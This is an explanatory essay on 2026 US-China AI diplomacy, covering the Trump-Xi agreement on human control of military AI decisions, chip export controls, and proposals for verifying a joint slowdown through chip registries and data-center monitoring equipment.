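The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a similar but narrower understanding that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

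These events support Bessent to some extent, since the talks began and continued while the United States was ahead. But neither country weakened its position by agreeing to a hotline or to human involvement in military decisions. Those measures mainly help both sides avoid misunderstandings, which they would want whoever was leading. A limit on AI development would be a much better test of whether a lead makes a deal easier, and neither side has accepted one.

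Trump's own explanation, however, suggests that a lead makes an agreement harder to reach. In September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is weak evidence that a lead makes the leader less interested in restraint, because Trump also opposes strict AI rules at home and might have refused guardrails even if the countries had been level. Xi's calls for cooperation don't prove that China would accept limits, since a follower has an obvious interest in slowing the leader.

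### Keeping chip controls while seeking a deal

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The next day, Bessent defended both policies, saying that American labs had to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models and that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicted that the new controls would test a fragile détente, but the controls did not prevent limited cooperation.

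A joint slowdown would be harder to separate from the export controls on chips. It would probably limit how much computing power each country could use to develop AI, and the controls are meant to keep China's share small. Chinese negotiators would want to know whether they were agreeing to a temporary pause or to a permanent disadvantage in chips.

The United States could bargain with the controls, but only if it were willing to relax them. More H200s might not be worth much to Beijing, since Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Better chips or chipmaking equipment would be more attractive, but supporters of a lead most want to withhold these. In May, Lawder reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Bessent, who was discussing AI guardrails in Beijing that week, said he did not know about the approvals, so the United States does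 not seem to have been bargaining with them.

Export controls can also make an agreement harder to verify. Marsh points out that they encourage smuggling and give China more reason to build its own chip industry. Inspectors would have to find the chips already smuggled into China or persuade Beijing to declare them, and a growing Chinese chip industry would add more chips, which wouldn't appear in American companies' sales records.

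Marsh is somewhat more hopeful about restricting chipmaking equipment while allowing exports of chips that can report their location or help verify how they are used. The equipment controls would then give China a reason to accept monitoring in exchange for more computing power, and the United States would know more about where that computing power was. This would shrink the US compute lead, probably by more than Amodei would accept. China might also distrust such chips, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20.

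The United States could make some preparations for an agreement while keeping almost all of its lead. Marsh wants a registry of advanced chips and their owners, which the government could start without China's help. Intelligence agencies could probably locate a large share of the world's AI chips, and US law already allows the government to collect information from companies at home. A country that relied on a lead would need the same information to know how much computing power its rival had.

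Marsh also wants engineers to develop equipment that would let a data center run approved models but not train new ones. If a deal required companies to switch their chips off, they would lose most of their revenue and lobby hard against the deal. With this equipment, they could keep serving customers. A government would need a few thousand vetted people to install and inspect the equipment, and would have to train them long before signing an agreement.

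Marsh's first agreement would have the United States and China disclose their progress in AI and let each other verify what was happening in their largest data centers, but it would not limit what either could build. This would help if the two countries disagreed about who was ahead. It would also reveal the size of the leader's advantage, which could calm a rival that had feared a larger gap or alarm one that had felt safe.

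Amodei and the American Enterprise Institute want to combine competition and cooperation more loosely. Axios reported in May that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had proposed a global system for governing AI that could include China. Under any of these proposals, the United States and China could probably coordinate on testing and emergencies, but a limit on development would force them to decide how much computing power China could have.

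The strategies may conflict most sharply over timing. A government that wants to negotiate from a larger lead has a reason to wait, and the effects of the latest controls may not be clear until 2028. Marsh wants talks on a verifiable deal to start as soon as possible, because each year there are more chips to track and China depends less on foreign suppliers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne identifies tariffs as the main unfinished business.
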